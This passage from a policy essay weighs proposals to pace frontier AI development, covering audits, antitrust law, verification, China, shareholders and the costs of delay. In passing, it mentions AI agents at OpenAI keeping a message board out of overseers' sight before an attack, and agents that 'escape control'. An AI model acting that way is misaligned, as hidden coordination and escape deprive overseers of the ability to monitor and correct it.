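That is still a large reduction, and audits might help in two other ways that Gan's model leaves out. First, the model does not account for how well the monitoring works. An auditor who had found the agents' message board at OpenAI in May could have prevented the July attack without slowing anyone's research, because the failure was in how the company handled a warning. Second, companies in the model choose a fixed level of research and cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they can, and faster news of a rival's progress makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. But auditors who report privately to one company's board do not give its rivals that news. The Accord would do more to slow the race if the auditors published at least whether each company had kept its commitments.

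### Antitrust law

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint promise to hold back better models could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring as saying that even the Accord's regular meetings may raise concerns.

Antitrust law restricts safety standards less than agreements on price. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, US authorities judge qualifying joint research and standards work by a "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. A limit on research also has different economic effects from a limit on output. In Gan's model, companies that do less capability research have more computing power left to serve customers with their existing AI models. But customers would wait longer for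 better ones, and Gan's model does not include prices, so Gan does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

Legislation is the best way around the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute has not conspired with anyone. OpenAI's plan would avoid a formal agreement by having each developer adopt the common limits individually. That may be legally safer, but it gives up the assurance that rivals will also hold back, which is what makes restraint attractive. Any company could abandon its limit when a rival released its next model.

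### Verification

The economic models suggest that a company gains most from a pacing agreement by secretly breaking it. Outsiders can't detect this just by counting chips. According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far below outside estimates, because better methods had replaced raw computing power.

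Someone therefore has to look inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations check such figures. Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than METR's redacted report might suggest, because an evaluator could see everything and publish only whether the company had stayed within a limit.

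Access alone won't make a company comply. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) replies that supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties. American nuclear utilities' own inspectors likewise needed a regulator that could close a plant. Amodei's November outline largely answers this objection by letting an agency block training. Until Congress passes something like it, Anthropic's evaluators can only report broken promises.

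### Chinese developers

A US law would not bind companies in China, and Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies halved their speed while Chinese companies kept theirs, a six-month lead would last a year and a twelve-month lead two years. By the time the lead ran out, the Americans would be only 6 to 12 months behind where they would otherwise have been. The longest they could delay without losing the lead is therefore equal to the lead itself, which at best is the low end of the year or two that Amodei wants.

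He answers that export controls on advanced chips could slow Chinese developers and lengthen the lead, and that the governments could negotiate. In November he welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House had announced in September. Export controls make negotiation harder, since China has less reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to hold it back. But the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear agents that escape control. Chinese progress may also depend partly on following American models, in which case slower American progress would slow China as well.

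The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks on the scale Amodei describes. It wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major advance, and it wants a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would answer the complaint that a few rich countries are writing rules for everyone, but it would take years, much longer than the 6 to 12 months.

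### Shareholders

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the first essay, and outside shareholders usually want growth. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf also remarked that Amodei, though very concerned about AI, was not concerned enough to delay the offering.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November, when Amodei announced the first delay, after slipping below their $83 offer price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors will tolerate delays. They may have thought six weeks too short to matter, or expected a licensing system to protect established companies from newcomers. Anthropic's founders hold enough votes to overrule public shareholders, so a falling share price would not by itself force them to speed up.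 It would sooner affect the company by making it more expensive to raise money for computing power.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he objects that Amodei's company was winning the race, and that even a chief executive's sincere moral concerns may conflict with their financial interests. He concludes that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself.

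The economics of pacing strengthen his case. A rule that slows every company equally preserves the leader's lead and gives it less to fear from a sudden breakthrough elsewhere. A threshold that only a well-staffed company can meet would protect the leader further. Anthropic also has a record of loosening its own commitments, and by late November AI safety advocates who had once been its allies were increasingly criticizing it, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

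This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write or administer the rules, but a weaker reason to reject them, because a proposal can benefit its author and still be sound. Companies with less to gain from freezing the current ranking, such as Musk's, also welcomed the September essay. The November outline would also give the decision to an agency that could stop Anthropic's own training, and would leave the company open to lawsuits and stricter state laws. Once legislators have drafted a bill with those features, Anthropic's support or opposition will be better evidence of its motives than either essay.

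### The case against slowing down

Some opponents of the proposals have an interest in fast development. A cap on computing power would cut demand for Nvidia's chips, as Parekh observes, while capability thresholds would not do so directly. But there are also serious arguments that don't rest on self-interest. If advanced AI determines which countries are strongest, a government that slows its own companies takes a national security risk that it can't easily reverse. OpenAI proposes limits but also credits competition with giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. An agency that decides who may train the best models would itself hold a lot of power, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that a government may use such power against a company for being too cautious.

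Of the drawbacks of slowing down, the lost benefits are the hardest to dismiss, and Amodei makes this point as strongly as anyone. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Criticizing him from the other side, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

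A rough calculation shows how the case for a slowdown depends on the number of people an AI catastrophe would kill and how much a delay would reduce its probability. Suppose a year's delay in medical progress would cause 6 million deaths, about a tenth of the deaths in the world each year. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill one person in a hundred, the reduction would have to be more than 7.5 percentage points. Someone who expects AI disasters to be limited, or doubts that another year of safety research would prevent many of them, can therefore oppose a slowdown without being careless about the risk.
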